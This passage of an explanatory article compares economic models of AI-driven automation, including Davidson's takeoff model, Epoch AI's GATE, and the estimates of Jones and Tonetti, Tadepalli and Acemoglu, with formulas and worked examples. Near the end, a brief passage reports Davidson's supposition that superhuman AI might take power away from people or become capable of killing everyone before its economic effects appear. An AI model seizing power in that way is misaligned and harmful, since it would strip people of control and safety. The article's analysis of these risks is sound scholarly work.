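| Full model without AI automation | 12 | 2.2-fold a year |
| Full model with AI automation | 5 | 6.3-fold a year |

The full model is slower than the simple version when AI gives no help, because it includes extra delays. Chip designs take time to reach production, for instance, and it takes years for new chips to build up into a larger total stock. The model also allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. In the best-guess scenario with automation, AI can readily automate all cognitive tasks in 2044, which puts the 20 percent mark around 2039. (The three-year median comes from simulations that vary the inputs, in which the gap is typically a little smaller.)

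Automation therefore shortens the interval by a factor of about 2.5, and a rough calculation gives the same result. Suppose each OOM adds the same share of tasks, and automating a share f of tasks multiplies the speed of progress by 1/(1 − f), the minimum gain in output from that automation. At 90 percent automation, progress is then ten times as fast as it would be without AI. Averaged over the whole gap, each OOM takes 40 percent as long as it otherwise would, a reduction by a factor of 2.5.

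The exact match is partly luck, because the calculation ignores diminishing returns and many other parts of the full model. But the calculation helps explain how progress can be very uneven over five years, since going from 20 to 60 percent takes three quarters of the time. The full model accelerates in a similar way. In the median of Davidson's simulations, software efficiency doubles every 2.4 years when full automation is five years away, and every 0.2 years when it is one year away.

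Software progress can accelerate even without more chips, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Suppose 1,000 AI researchers take a year to double the total amount of software research ever done. If each doubling of research doubles efficiency 1.25 times, software becomes about 2.4 times as efficient, and the same chips can run about 2,400 researchers. The next doubling of total research requires twice as much work, but 2,400 researchers can finish it in about ten months.

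If each doubling of research produced less than one doubling of efficiency, each successive doubling of efficiency would take longer. Davidson estimates 1.25, only slightly above that threshold, and expects returns to fall over time.

### Why research tasks have their own thresholds

The feedback depends on how much of AI research has been automated, which may differ from the share for the whole economy. Davidson expects AI research to be automated first, because programmers have produced a lot of code that AI can learn from and most AI research doesn't require handling physical objects. AI researchers also know their own work well and can start using a new tool without selling it to customers or satisfying as many regulators.

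He therefore sets slightly lower training requirements for software and hardware research tasks than for tasks in the general economy. When AI can readily automate 20 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks, it might already have automated 40 percent of research tasks. By the formula for the minimum gain, automating 20 percent of research tasks raises the amount of research by at least a quarter, and automating 40 percent raises it by at least two thirds. The extra research makes the largest training run grow faster, so AI gets from 20 to 100 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks sooner.

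Takeoff looks slower when measured from the point where AI can automate 20 percent of research tasks, because that point comes earlier, when AI has had less time to speed up its own development. The median in Davidson's simulations is 4.3 years on this measure, compared with 2.9 years for the general economy. Lower thresholds for research can therefore make takeoff in the economy more abrupt and give AI researchers earlier warning of it.

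### Running AI for longer instead of training it more

So far, each task has needed a fixed amount of training compute. But developers can often get better results from the same model by using more compute to run it. Davidson cites work at OpenAI in which generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best one improved performance as much as making the model 30 times larger.

By the time developers could train AI to do every cognitive task, they would also have the computing power to run many copies of it. A training run of 10³⁶ effective FLOP that lasted about four months would use 10²⁹ FLOP per second. Davidson assumes that running an AI that matches one human professional takes 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, so the same computers could run about 10 trillion of these AIs. By comparison, tens of thousands of people were working on software for the most advanced AI.

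Developers could use some of this computing power to make up for a smaller training run. In one of Davidson's examples, they train AI with 10³⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of what full automation would normally require, and then run it on enough computers for 100 billion fully capable systems. Because the AI is less capable, it might do only as much work as 1 billion such systems. That would still be far more than the research workforce could do.

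He thinks this could reduce the training run needed for full automation by 1 to 3 OOMs, or possibly more. Including it in the model brings full automation forward by about five years in his best-guess scenario. The effect probably varies a lot between tasks. Generating 100 answers helps with a maths problem because it is often possible to check which one is right, but it helps much less with a business strategy whose results take years to appear.

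## How does the GATE model turn compute into automation?

In GATE, as in Davidson's model, the share of tasks that AI can do rises with effective compute. The models differ mainly in how they determine investment. Davidson assumed how fast spending would grow before and after wake-up, whereas in GATE an imaginary planner decides every year how much of the world's output to spend on AI.

GATE has three modules. An AI development module calculates how much effective compute a given amount of money buys. An automation module converts that compute into the share of tasks automated and the number of AI workers. A macroeconomic module then calculates what people, AI workers and capital produce together, and the planner spends part of that output on more AI.

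### Buying effective compute

The planner can get more effective compute by buying chips or by paying for research on hardware or software. Better software makes every existing chip more useful, while better hardware improves only chips bought later. In a review of GATE that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub writes that, as far as he knows, nobody had modelled this difference before.

In *GATE*, chips get more expensive the faster the planner buys them, because chip factories take about two years to build and their suppliers struggle to expand quickly. If the planner adds chips at 10 percent of the existing stock per year, they cost about a third more than the normal price. At 50 percent they cost almost four times the normal price, and at 100 percent ten times. The stock also shrinks by about 30 percent a year as chips fail, so the planner has to keep buying to hold the total constant.

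Doubling the annual research budget has the immediate effect of making efficiency improve only about 10 percent faster, for both hardware and software. Progress slows to a stop as efficiency approaches fixed limits. By default, software can become at most 10,000 times as efficient as it was in 2025, and a dollar of hardware can provide at most 100,000 times as much computation. Epoch's researchers call the software limit "highly speculative".

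### From effective compute to a share of tasks

Three settings determine the share of tasks, f, that AI can do. T is the effective compute at which AI can do every task. The gap, Δ, is the number of OOMs below T at which automation starts to rise. The initial share, f₀, is what AI can do before that point. If C is the effective compute available, then

$$f = \begin{cases} f_0 & \text{if } C \le T/10^{\Delta} \\[4pt] f_0 + (1-f_0)\,\dfrac{\log_{10} C - \log_{10}\left(T/10^{\Delta}\right)}{\Delta} & \text{if } T/10^{\Delta} < C \le T \\[4pt] 1 & \text{if } C > T \end{cases}$$

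f stays at its initial value, f₀, until effective compute reaches T/10^Δ. It then rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, gaining the same number of percentage points with each tenfold increase, and reaches 100 percent at T. The paper writes f₀ as f_init and Δ as Δ_FLOP. Epoch's researchers chose this shape because it is simple, and the model would work with other shapes.

Suppose T is 10³⁶ FLOP, the gap is 4 OOMs and the initial share is 5 percent. Automation starts to rise at 10³² FLOP. The other 95 percent of tasks lie within the next four OOMs, so each OOM adds 23.75 percentage points:

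| Effective compute (FLOP) | Share of tasks AI can do |
|---|---|
| 10³² or less | 5% |
| 10³³ | 28.75% |
| 10³⁴ | 52.5% |
| 10³⁵ | 76.25% |
| 10³⁶ or more | 100% |

AI passes 20 percent of tasks at about 4 × 10³² FLOP (10^32.6). Going from 20 to 100 percent therefore takes about 3.4 orders of magnitude more compute, even though the gap is 4.

Davidson's gap starts at 20 percent and GATE's starts at the initial share, so the same gap value means different things in the two models. To get Davidson's 4 OOMs between 20 and 100 percent in this example, a GATE user would have to set the gap to 4.75. The two definitions agree only if the initial share is 20 percent, the top of the range that Epoch's researchers suggest. Their notation is inconsistent, since a formula in the appendix starts the gap at 20 percent while the mapping function starts it at the initial share.

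By default, the initial share is 10 percent, which Epoch's researchers chose mainly to match how much the world spends on computing. They took T from Bio Anchors and set it at about 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP. The default gap is 55 percent of the distance between the largest training run at the start of 2025 and T. That distance is 10.8 OOMs, so the gap is about 5.9 OOMs.

In GATE, about 5.3 of those orders of magnitude lie between automating 20 percent of tasks and automating all of them, compared with 4 in Davidson's best guess. At the average speed of his best-guess simulation, crossing the wider gap would take about 6.6 years instead of 5. It is reasonable for the gap to be somewhat wider, since full automation in GATE includes physical work.

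This gap is based on much less evidence than Davidson's. Epoch's researchers note that other studies expect AI to become able to automate or affect a lot of work over the next decade. On current trends, training runs would grow by about 5 OOMs in that time, to around 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, so they have automation start to rise at that level. They call the evidence weak and suggest a range of 40 to 80 percent for the fraction. Because this parameter is a fraction, raising T also widens the gap. The gap is 4 OOMs with T at 10³³ FLOP and more than 8 with T at 10⁴¹.

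The two models also measure effective compute in different units. Davidson's uses FLOP with 2020 software, and GATE uses FLOP with 2025 software. If software efficiency doubles every 16 months, as Epoch's researchers assume it does at the start, a 2025 FLOP is equivalent to about 13 FLOP from 2020. GATE's default T is then about 40 times Davidson's requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP. Epoch's researchers may not have intended this difference, since Bio Anchors uses 2020 software.

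### Digital workers

To work out how much of each task AI actually does, GATE counts "digital workers". One digital worker on a task does as much of it as one person would, so

$$\text{digital workers on a task} = \frac{\text{compute used to run AI on the task}}{\text{compute needed to match one person}}$$

In GATE, harder tasks take more compute per worker to run. The model ranks tasks from easiest to hardest and uses the same ranking to set how much training each one requires. Epoch's researchers put the easiest task at 10¹⁵ FLOP a year, based on computers reading printed characters, one of the first tasks that machines took over. They put the hardest at 10²⁴ FLOP a year, based on an estimate of the human brain's computation, which they raised by one or two orders of magnitude because the brain is so efficient. A task halfway along the ranking takes about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a year.

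GATE assumes that the world had 10²⁸ FLOP a year available to run AI at the start of 2025, enough for 10 trillion digital workers on the easiest task but only 10,000 on the hardest.

As in Davidson's model, extra running compute can make up for a smaller training run. By default, making up for each missing OOM of training compute takes two extra OOMs of running compute. The maximum is five extra OOMs, so an AI model can do tasks that require up to 2.5 OOMs more training compute than it had.

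Suppose the largest training run in the earlier example used 10³³ FLOP. With the normal amount of running compute, the resulting model could do 29 percent of tasks. With the maximum extra running compute, it could do as much as a model trained on about 3 × 10³⁵ FLOP, or 88 percent of tasks. A task that requires 10³⁴ FLOP of training, ten times what the model had, would take 100 times as much running compute as it would with a large enough model. This multiple shrinks as training runs grow.

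The C in the mapping function already includes this extra reach. In the default settings, a training run of 10³⁴ FLOP is therefore enough to make AI able to do every task, even though T is about 3 × 10³⁶. This 2.5 OOM difference is within Davidson's range of 1 to 3 OOMs for the same effect. The effect lowers the training compute needed at both ends of the gap equally, so automation comes earlier but the gap stays the same width.

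When the hardest tasks can first be automated, a single digital worker doing one of them needs 10²⁹ FLOP a year, ten times what the whole world had for running AI at the start of 2025. Even if the planner used 10³⁴ FLOP a year on such a task, as much as the entire training run, it could run only 100,000 digital workers. So f can reach 100 percent while people still do most of the hardest work.

Golub thinks this part of the model needs a clearer justification. Companies usually charge the most per token (a small unit of text) for their largest models, but in GATE a larger model needs less computation to do a hard task. Golub suggests that a larger model might solve the problem more directly and so use less computation overall, despite using more per step. He asks Epoch's researchers to set out the relationship explicitly. Epoch's numbers come from Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), who estimated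 that most individual techniques can shift only 1 or 2 orders of magnitude of compute between training and running a model.

### From workers to output

On each task that AI can do, GATE adds the digital workers to the people. It then combines all the tasks into a total amount of labour, with σ at 0.61, and combines that with capital:

$$\text{output} = A \times \text{labour}^{0.65} \times \text{capital}^{0.35}$$

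A is the general level of technology, which stays constant. Capital limits output less strictly in GATE than in Davidson's model, because enough labour could raise output to any level even if the amount of capital stayed the same. Each doubling of labour, however, would raise output by only about 57 percent.

Before full automation, the tasks that only people can do limit total labour, because the human workforce grows by 0.25 percent a year. After full automation, the planner can expand labour by buying compute, as it expands capital by buying machines. Doubling labour and capital doubles output, so the economy can grow quickly without any increase in total factor productivity (A).

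Epoch's researchers call this "labor accumulation", a phrase they describe as a metaphor. Golub calls the idea his only real disagreement with them. He thinks algorithms and specialised equipment accumulate but digital workers don't, because a digital worker is just a running copy of a program that somebody can switch off. The disagreement doesn't affect the calculations.

GATE has two extreme settings for what happens to workers whose tasks AI automates. By default, they move immediately to tasks that AI can't yet do. In the other setting, each worker can do only one task and never works again once AI automates it. The formula for workers who can't move shows that the second setting lowers the ceiling on output, but Epoch's researchers write that the choice of setting typically has modest effects on the path of growth. They left out intermediate settings because the planner would then have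 to consider which tasks AI was about to automate before assigning workers.

### A planner who sees what is coming

The planner in GATE knows from the first year how much compute full automation requires and what that automation will be worth, so the model does not need a wake-up like the one in Davidson's model.

Each year, the planner divides the world's output between consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital. It also divides the available compute between training AI and running it. It discounts future benefits by 5 percent a year and values an extra dollar of consumption about 63 percent less when consumption doubles. This gives the planner a reason not to sacrifice much today for people who will be far richer.

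A computer searches for the best plan because no formula gives it directly. It starts with a guess for every decision over about 160 years and adjusts the guesses together until it finds no further improvement. A decision in 2025 can therefore depend on what AI will be able to do in 2045.

With the default settings, the planner immediately spends about 20 percent of world output on AI, or nearly 20 trillion dollars a year. Actual spending on compute was around 200 billion dollars a year, according to the researchers. In the post announcing *GATE*, they call the model's spending unrealistic and attribute results like this partly to the assumption that AI can replace people in every task without additional equipment such as robots.

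Foresight must also be a large part of the explanation, since real investors don't know that full automation is coming. Davidson's approach seems closer to how investors have behaved so far, but he had to guess the date and strength of their response. In GATE, investment at least depends on costs and expected benefits, so users can change either one and see how investment responds.

Golub points out that private investors in complete, competitive markets would make the same choices as the planner, except in research, where the benefits spill over to others. Epoch's researchers chose a planner partly to avoid making assumptions about how AI companies compete. The drawback is that GATE produces no wages, prices or interest rates for economists to compare with those in real markets.

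### Default settings and results

The table lists the main settings for automation and investment. Where the paper's tables and text give different values, the table here uses those in Epoch AI's current documentation.

| Setting | Default | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute for full automation (T) | 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP | 10³³ to 10⁴¹ |
| Gap, as a fraction of the distance from the largest 2025 training run to T | 0.55 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
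| Initial automated share | 10% | 5% to 20% |
| Largest training run at the start of 2025 | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ |
| Compute to match one person, easiest task | 10¹⁵ FLOP a year | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Extra compute for the hardest task | 9 OOMs | 7 to 11 |
| Maximum extra running compute | 5 OOMs | 3 to 7 |
| Running compute that replaces 1 OOM of training | 2 OOMs | 1 to 4 |
| Initial spending on compute | 200 billion dollars a year | 50 to 800 billion |
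| Discount rate | 5% a year | 3% to 7% |

Epoch's researchers report that investment in compute may exceed 10 percent of world GDP, about 50 times its level when they released the model in March 2025. Most of this spending comes before AI produces much, and some of it replaces investment in ordinary capital. Even with modest returns to research, the world gets enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. This result depends on the assumption that enough compute can automate every task.

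During automation, the world economy grows 2 to 20 times as fast as its recent average of about 3 percent a year, or roughly 6 to 60 percent a year. Growth speeds up most when AI can already do a large share of tasks, as expected when σ is below 1. The economic gains arrive over roughly a decade, which is longer than Davidson's three-year median, but he measured what AI could readily do.

Epoch AI's researchers don't present these results as forecasts, and they trust the general pattern more than the numbers. Some results may be errors, because the calculation can end on a plan that isn't the best one. In its guide to the online version, Epoch AI suggests changing the settings slightly when a result looks strange. If the result then changes a lot, the calculation has probably gone wrong.

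### Uncertain investors and shared research

Two optional additions make the planner invest more cautiously. One makes the planner uncertain whether AI will eventually automate every task. Users list several possible limits on automation, such as 50, 80 and 100 percent of tasks, and give each a probability. The planner rules out a limit only when AI passes it.

Suppose the planner starts with a 50 percent chance that automation stops at half of all tasks, a 30 percent chance that it stops at 80 percent and a 20 percent chance that it never stops. Once AI automates more than half of all tasks, the rule in the paper raises the chance of full automation from 20 to 40 percent. (Epoch's documentation gives 45 percent for the same example because it divides the eliminated probability evenly between the two remaining outcomes.) Once AI passes 80 percent, the planner is certain that full automation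 is possible.

With this addition, the planner invests less at first, and automation and growth come later. It is the closest thing in GATE to Davidson's wake-up, with investors becoming more confident as AI improves. But the planner still knows exactly how much compute each further task needs if automation continues, and so has far more foresight than real investors.

The other addition accounts for research that benefits people who didn't pay for it. A company that finds a better training method keeps only part of the benefit because competitors can copy it, so the company spends less on research than the planner would. GATE can represent this by dividing the planner's estimate of how much its research spending achieves by a number between 2 and 20, with 8 as the default. Hardware and software then improve more slowly, though the slowdown may be mild because research spending has a small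 immediate effect in GATE. If spending fell to an eighth of its previous level, efficiency would at first improve only about a quarter more slowly.

According to the paper's appendix, the planner decides using the reduced estimate of returns, and the simulation then uses the true returns. But according to Epoch's documentation, the addition also lowers the true returns, which exaggerates the slowdown.

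Golub isn't convinced that companies do too little AI research from society's point of view. They don't pay for the risks their research creates for everyone else, and they may overspend in the hope of winning a monopoly. He recommends studying these effects by adding taxes and subsidies to the model, which he thinks would be easy.

### What GATE leaves out

General technology, the A in the production formula, stays constant in GATE, so AI can't speed up research in fields such as medicine or energy. Epoch's researchers think this may make their growth estimates much too low. They left out this effect partly because, in many cases, it would make the economy grow so explosively that the planner's problem would become very hard to solve.

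Other omissions probably make automation in GATE too fast. The model doesn't treat data as a separate input, but developers could run short of data even with plenty of compute, especially for tasks that AI can learn only through physical experience.

The model also assumes that developers can put any amount of compute into a single training run. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) found that the time needed to move data between chips could severely limit training beyond about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP. By default, GATE requires a training run of 10³⁴ effective FLOP for full automation. Even at maximum software efficiency, that run would use 10³⁰ FLOP of actual computation, which is within the 10²⁸ to 10³¹ range.

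GATE has a fixed list of tasks, so people never get new kinds of work when AI takes over the old ones. Golub considers this especially relevant to a model of full automation and asks for a fuller discussion of how it affects the results. Epoch's researchers acknowledge the omission and say they hope to add new tasks in a later version.

Golub is more concerned that σ stays the same throughout the simulation. Citing Ide and Talamàs (2025), he argues that AI might begin by doing routine work that makes experienced people more productive, and later supervise or replace them. He suspects that many of GATE's qualitative results might not hold if σ could change over time or differ across the economy. In the GATE paper, Epoch's researchers cite the same work and accept that a single fixed σ is too simple.

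GATE is also unreliable near and beyond full automation. Training in the model mainly increases the share of tasks that AI can do, so the planner stops training once that share reaches 100 percent. Epoch's researchers point out that more training could still be valuable in reality, because AI might learn to do useful things that no person can.

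## When is a task that AI could do actually handed to it?

An AI system may be able to do a task but cost more than the person who does it now. Even when AI is cheaper, a company may take years to reorganise its work, and there may not be enough computing power to run AI on every task it can do.

The models deal with these obstacles in different places. Davidson's definition of "readily" covers some of them, but his simulations leave out actual delays. *GATE* accounts for a shortage of computing power by counting digital workers. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a comparison of costs determines which tasks machines do.

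### When the machine is cheaper

Jones and Tonetti assume that firms give each task to either people or capital, whichever costs less. Capital includes AI as well as older machines. A firm automates a task when

$$\frac{\text{capital's productivity on the task}}{\text{labour's productivity on the task}} \ge \frac{\text{price of capital}}{\text{wage}}$$

In the model, ψₖ and ψₗ are the productivities, and r and w are the prices. There is no separate test of whether a machine can do the task. If a machine is very bad at the task, its productivity is close to zero, so its cost is very high.

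Suppose a clerk earns 40 dollars an hour and processes 20 invoices in that time, so each invoice costs 2 dollars. Renting a computer to run AI costs 5 dollars an hour, an eighth of the clerk's wage. AI is therefore cheaper once it can process more than an eighth as many invoices per hour as the clerk, which is 2.5. If its speed doubles every year, the costs might look like this:

| Year | Invoices per hour of computing | Cost per invoice with AI | Cost per invoice with a clerk |
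|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | $4.00 | $2.00 |
| 1 | 2.5 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| 2 | 5 | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| 3 | 10 | $0.50 | $2.00 |

In year 0, AI can already process invoices accurately, but nobody has a reason to use it. The firm switches in year 1, when AI is still eight times slower than the clerk.

The date depends on the wage and the price of computing as well as on the AI. If clerks earned 10 dollars an hour, each invoice would cost 50 cents to process by hand, and the firm would wait until year 3 to switch. Automation can change both the wage and the price of computing. If demand for AI doubled the rent on computers to 10 dollars an hour, the firm that pays 40-dollar wages would switch in year 2.

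Jones and Tonetti's condition leaves out the one-off cost of switching. In year 2, AI saves a dollar per invoice. If new accounting software costs 200,000 dollars, a company with 500,000 invoices a year recovers the money in about five months, but one with 5,000 invoices would need 40 years at that rate. Davidson's definition of "profitable" accounts for these engineering and workflow costs, so a task can meet Jones and Tonetti's condition well before it meets his.

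### Why the switch itself adds nothing

The firm in the example pays 2 dollars per invoice both before and after it switches to AI in year 1. It saves money only in later years, as AI keeps getting cheaper and the cost of clerks doesn't fall.

Jones and Tonetti prove that the same is true of the whole economy if productivity and prices change gradually. Each task moves to machines at the moment when the two costs are equal, so the move adds nothing to total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Growth in TFP is instead

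$$\text{TFP growth} = \text{baseline} + s_K \times (\text{growth of capital's productivity} - \text{growth of labour's productivity})$$

The baseline is growth from people getting better at their tasks and from any other sources. The second term is the extra growth from using machines that improve faster than people. In that term, s_K is capital's share of income. If capital earns 35 percent of income and machines improve 4 percentage points a year faster than people, the extra growth is 1.4 percentage points a year.

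Automating more tasks still matters because it keeps s_K, the share of income that goes to machines, from shrinking. With σ below 1, if no new tasks were automated, that share would fall as machines got cheaper to use, and the extra growth would decline too.

This result differs from the earlier example, in which automating half of all tasks at least doubled output, because AI was added to the workforce there, whereas firms in Jones and Tonetti's model have to take capital away from other tasks to automate a new one. People then concentrate on fewer tasks, which raises output, but capital is spread over more tasks, which lowers it. At the moment of the switch, the two effects cancel out.

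How much growth we attribute to automation therefore depends on how long after the switch we measure. Jones and Tonetti compare this with asking how much new companies contribute to growth. Apple and Google added very little in their first year but a great deal since. Similarly, a study comparing a firm that automated with one that didn't will usually include the effect of several years of machine improvements in its estimate.

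AI may not always improve as gradually as the proof requires. If AI made too many mistakes with invoices until year 3, the cost would then fall from 2 dollars to 50 cents in one step, and switching to AI would itself bring a large gain. Jones and Tonetti allow for an initial jump in such cases. Jumps seem more likely with AI than with tractors, since a single new model can make AI reliable enough for many tasks at once.

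### When there is too little AI to go round

A firm that rents computers can compare prices. An AI laboratory with a fixed number of chips has to decide which tasks to use them on. Tadepalli models this choice for AI research, assuming that the laboratory divides its people and chips between tasks so as to produce as much research as possible. He finds a point of full use, beyond which AI that can do more tasks brings no benefit:

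$$f^* = \frac{X}{L+X}$$

L is the number of human researchers. X is the amount of AI labour the chips can supply, measured in researchers' worth of work. (Tadepalli writes f as α.)

A hypothetical laboratory has 100 equally important tasks, 1,000 researchers and enough chips to do the work of another 4,000. X is four times L, so the point of full use is 80 percent. When AI can do 80 of the tasks, it does the work of 50 researchers on each, and the 1,000 people work on the other 20, with 50 on each.

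Now suppose AI becomes able to do 90 tasks. If the laboratory gives it all 90, each gets only about 44 researchers' worth of work, while the people all work on the last ten tasks, at 100 per task. With σ below 1, the extra work on ten tasks can't make up for the shortfall on 90. The laboratory does better if 500 people go back to tasks that AI can do, which gives every task 50 researchers' worth of work, the same as when AI could do only 80 tasks.

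If σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's formula implies that this laboratory's research output is 1.7 times its level without AI once AI can do 20 percent of tasks. The multiple rises to 3.4 at 50 percent and 5 at 80 percent, then stays at 5 up to 100 percent.

The amount of AI needed rises steeply near full automation. To make full use of AI that can do 90 percent of tasks, the laboratory needs nine times as much AI labour as human labour. At 99 percent, it needs 99 times as much. More efficient software helps because the same chips can then do more work. If efficiency doubled in the example, X would be eight times L and the point of full use would rise to 89 percent. (Tadepalli's condition for an explosion in AI progress therefore requires both ability and efficiency to improve fast enough.)

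Whether this limit matters depends on how much computing power AI needs to match a person. With the 10 trillion copies of fully capable AI that Davidson expects, the point of full use would be so close to 100 percent that the limit would make no difference. But GATE's figure for the hardest task at the start of 2025 is only 10,000 digital workers. Tadepalli assumes AI is equally efficient at every task it can do, so his formula may understate the shortage on hard tasks and overstate it on easy ones.

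### The speed of capability and the speed of impact

Even an organisation with cheap and plentiful AI may take a long time to start using it. Davidson distinguishes the actual lag from the necessary lag, which is how long the change would take if the organisation made it a priority. His definition of "readily" limits the necessary lag to a year but puts no limit on the actual lag.

Electricity is a well-known case of a long lag. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) describes how early 20th-century factories still drove their machines from a central shaft, so they had to group similar machines together. Large productivity gains came only in the 1910s, about thirty years after the technology was invented, once smaller motors let factories power each machine separately and set up assembly lines. A technology that needs a new factory layout would probably fail Davidson's one-year test, however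 profitable it eventually became.

Delays in adopting AI can lengthen the interval between 20 and 100 percent even if we measure only what AI could do, because AI helps to develop better AI. If companies are slow to use early systems, those systems contribute less to research, chip production and economic growth, and the next systems arrive later. Davidson doesn't expect this effect to be large, because AI laboratories and chip makers can use AI internally, where they face fewer regulations and don't have to win over customers who distrust it.

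Lags can also shorten the interval if weak systems take longer to install than strong ones. Davidson's effective FLOP gap already accounts for part of this, since a system that takes more than a year to install doesn't count towards the 20 percent.

He expects the interval to be longer for AI's actual impact than for its capabilities, mainly because people will be cautious about deploying it. Competition may limit the delay in strategically important fields. His one major exception is AI far above human ability, which might remove the delays by speeding up deployment or by taking power away from people. Most of its impact could then come quite suddenly.

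This affects how much warning people would get before AI becomes dangerous. Davidson's simulations suggest a gap between AI actually adding $10 trillion a year to world output and AI becoming capable of killing everyone. He expects the real gap to be much shorter, and thinks the dangerous AI could even come first. In that case, anyone who waited for a large economic effect before preparing would be too late.

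Davidson generally lengthened his takeoff estimates by about 30 percent to allow for slow deployment, slow movement of workers and other work his model omits, such as gathering data. He also added about 10 percent more probability to a takeoff of under a year, mostly because AI progress might jump. His median stayed at about three years, but the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile widened from 0.8–12.5 years to 0.3–20 years. These figures include ordinary testing before release but no unusually long delays for safety.

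### A small estimate from the same kind of share

Economists also use task shares to estimate how much AI will raise productivity over a fixed period. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) multiplies the share of tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving on those tasks. This follows from a version of Hulten's theorem, under which a small cost saving in one part of the economy raises total productivity by that saving multiplied by the part's share of GDP.

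Aghion and Bunel break the calculation into four inputs. The first is the share of tasks exposed to AI, meaning those AI could significantly speed up. Eloundou and colleagues (2023) put it at 19.9 percent, weighted by GDP. The second is the share of exposed tasks on which using AI would be profitable, for which Acemoglu uses 23 percent. Multiplying the two gives about 4.6 percent of tasks.

On those tasks, Acemoglu expects AI to save 27 percent of labour costs, which make up 57 percent of total costs. That would raise TFP by 0.7 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

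If AI saves about a quarter of the labour on a task, people still do most of it, so the 4.6 percent is not an automated share in the sense of the growth models. Comparing it with Davidson's 20 percent would make automation look more advanced than Acemoglu expects.

Aghion and Bunel use the same formula but choose different inputs:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel, baseline | Aghion and Bunel, range |
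|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share of tasks | 19.9% | 60% | 18.5–68% |
| Share of those on which AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 23–80% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 27–40% |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Extra TFP growth per year (percentage points) | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.07–1.24 |

Their best argument is that keeping the 23 percent figure for ten years assumes that AI gets no cheaper. The figure comes from Svanberg and colleagues (2024), who studied only computer vision and asked whether it would be profitable for US firms at the costs of the time. They also estimated the effect of falling costs. If costs fell by 22 percent a year, a rate that Aghion and Bunel take from data on computing prices, AI would be profitable on about half of the exposed tasks within ten years. If costs halved every year, the share would be about 80 percent.

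But changing the profitable share to 50 percent raises Acemoglu's estimate only to about 0.15 points a year. The largest part of the tenfold difference comes from tripling the exposed share to 60 percent, and the case for that is weaker. The 60 percent figure comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require, not of individual tasks. It also isn't weighted by GDP, and Aghion and Bunel have to assume that weighting would make little difference.

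The rest of the difference comes from the estimated savings. Acemoglu averaged the results of a study of writing tasks and one of customer service. He excluded an experiment that found a 56 percent gain for programmers, because he considered its task too narrow. Aghion and Bunel included it.

They also made a separate estimate from history. AI would add 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth if it matched the effect of electricity in Europe in the 1920s, and 0.8 points if it matched the effect of digital technology in the United States in the late 1990s. They expect such a boost to end once the whole economy has adopted AI.

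None of these figures includes AI's effect on research, which Aghion and Bunel think could raise growth permanently. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that Acemoglu sets out to assess AI's overall economic effect but leaves out the most important ways it could have one. This criticism is fair if we read 0.07 points as a forecast of everything AI will do, but the figure is more defensible as an estimate of savings on existing tasks with 2023 tools.

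### What later evidence has changed

Later estimates based on the same approach are mostly higher. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. It estimates that 40 percent of US labour income is in exposed work, about twice Acemoglu's share. Using that share with Acemoglu's other inputs would raise his estimate to about 0.14 points a year. *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2025) also starts from Acemoglu's method and arrives at 0.3 to 0.9 points.

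The highest of the newer figures is Anthropic's estimate of a gain of 0.7 to 1.8 points a year, based on how people use its Claude models and reported in a blog post, *AI Economics* (2026). Usage data shows which tasks people have chosen to hand over. But people probably start with the tasks on which AI helps most, so the savings may not carry over to other work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result.

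AI has also become cheaper much faster than Aghion and Bunel assumed. In 2025 work cited by Tadepalli, Gundlach and colleagues used the prices of openly available models to estimate the computation needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Better algorithms alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of about 3.2 a year, with a plausible range from 1.5 to 6.8. A factor of 3.2 is a fall of 69 percent a year, faster than in the most optimistic scenario in Svanberg and colleagues' study.

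The 23 percent would soon be badly out of date if the whole cost of using AI fell that quickly, but computing is only part of that cost. The company in the invoice example still has to buy new accounting software and retrain its staff, and cheaper computing does little to reduce those expenses.

National statistics don't yet show how much AI raises productivity. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated that US labour productivity was 1.9 percentage points above its 2015–2019 trend about two and a half years after ChatGPT's release. That is an extra 0.7 points a year, almost exactly what Aghion and Bunel estimated AI would add to growth in total factor productivity (TFP). But AI is only one possible cause of the increase, and labour productivity, unlike TFP, can also rise because workers have more equipment.

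## What share of tasks do the models take as automated today?

Davidson put the automated share of tasks, f, at under 1 percent in 2023. Epoch AI's GATE model starts in 2025 with a share of 10 percent, and Jones and Tonetti put the share for US private business in 2023 at 81 percent. These figures can all be right because they are based on different lists of tasks and count different machines as automation.

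Nobody keeps a record of which tasks machines can do, so modellers have to infer the share indirectly. Davidson used the size of the AI market, Epoch's researchers used spending on computing, and Jones and Tonetti asked a language model.

### Davidson's estimate from AI sales

Davidson concluded that AI in 2023 could readily automate less than 1 percent of cognitive tasks. He valued automating 20 percent of them at about 10 trillion dollars a year, so 1 percent would add about 500 billion dollars a year to world output. Published estimates of the AI market that year ranged from 10 to 100 billion dollars, though he didn't know how reliable they were. AI can be worth more to its users than they pay for it, but it would have had to be worth 5 to 50 times what they paid to reach 500 billion.

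Sales are an imperfect guide to f because they cover only what customers already buy, whereas Davidson defines f to include any task that AI could readily take over. Revenue also understates the value of tasks that have become cheap. Davidson allows for this by comparing the 500 billion with AI's effect on total output, but economists can't observe that effect directly, so he had to start from revenue.

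### How a limit of 1 percent shortens the forecast

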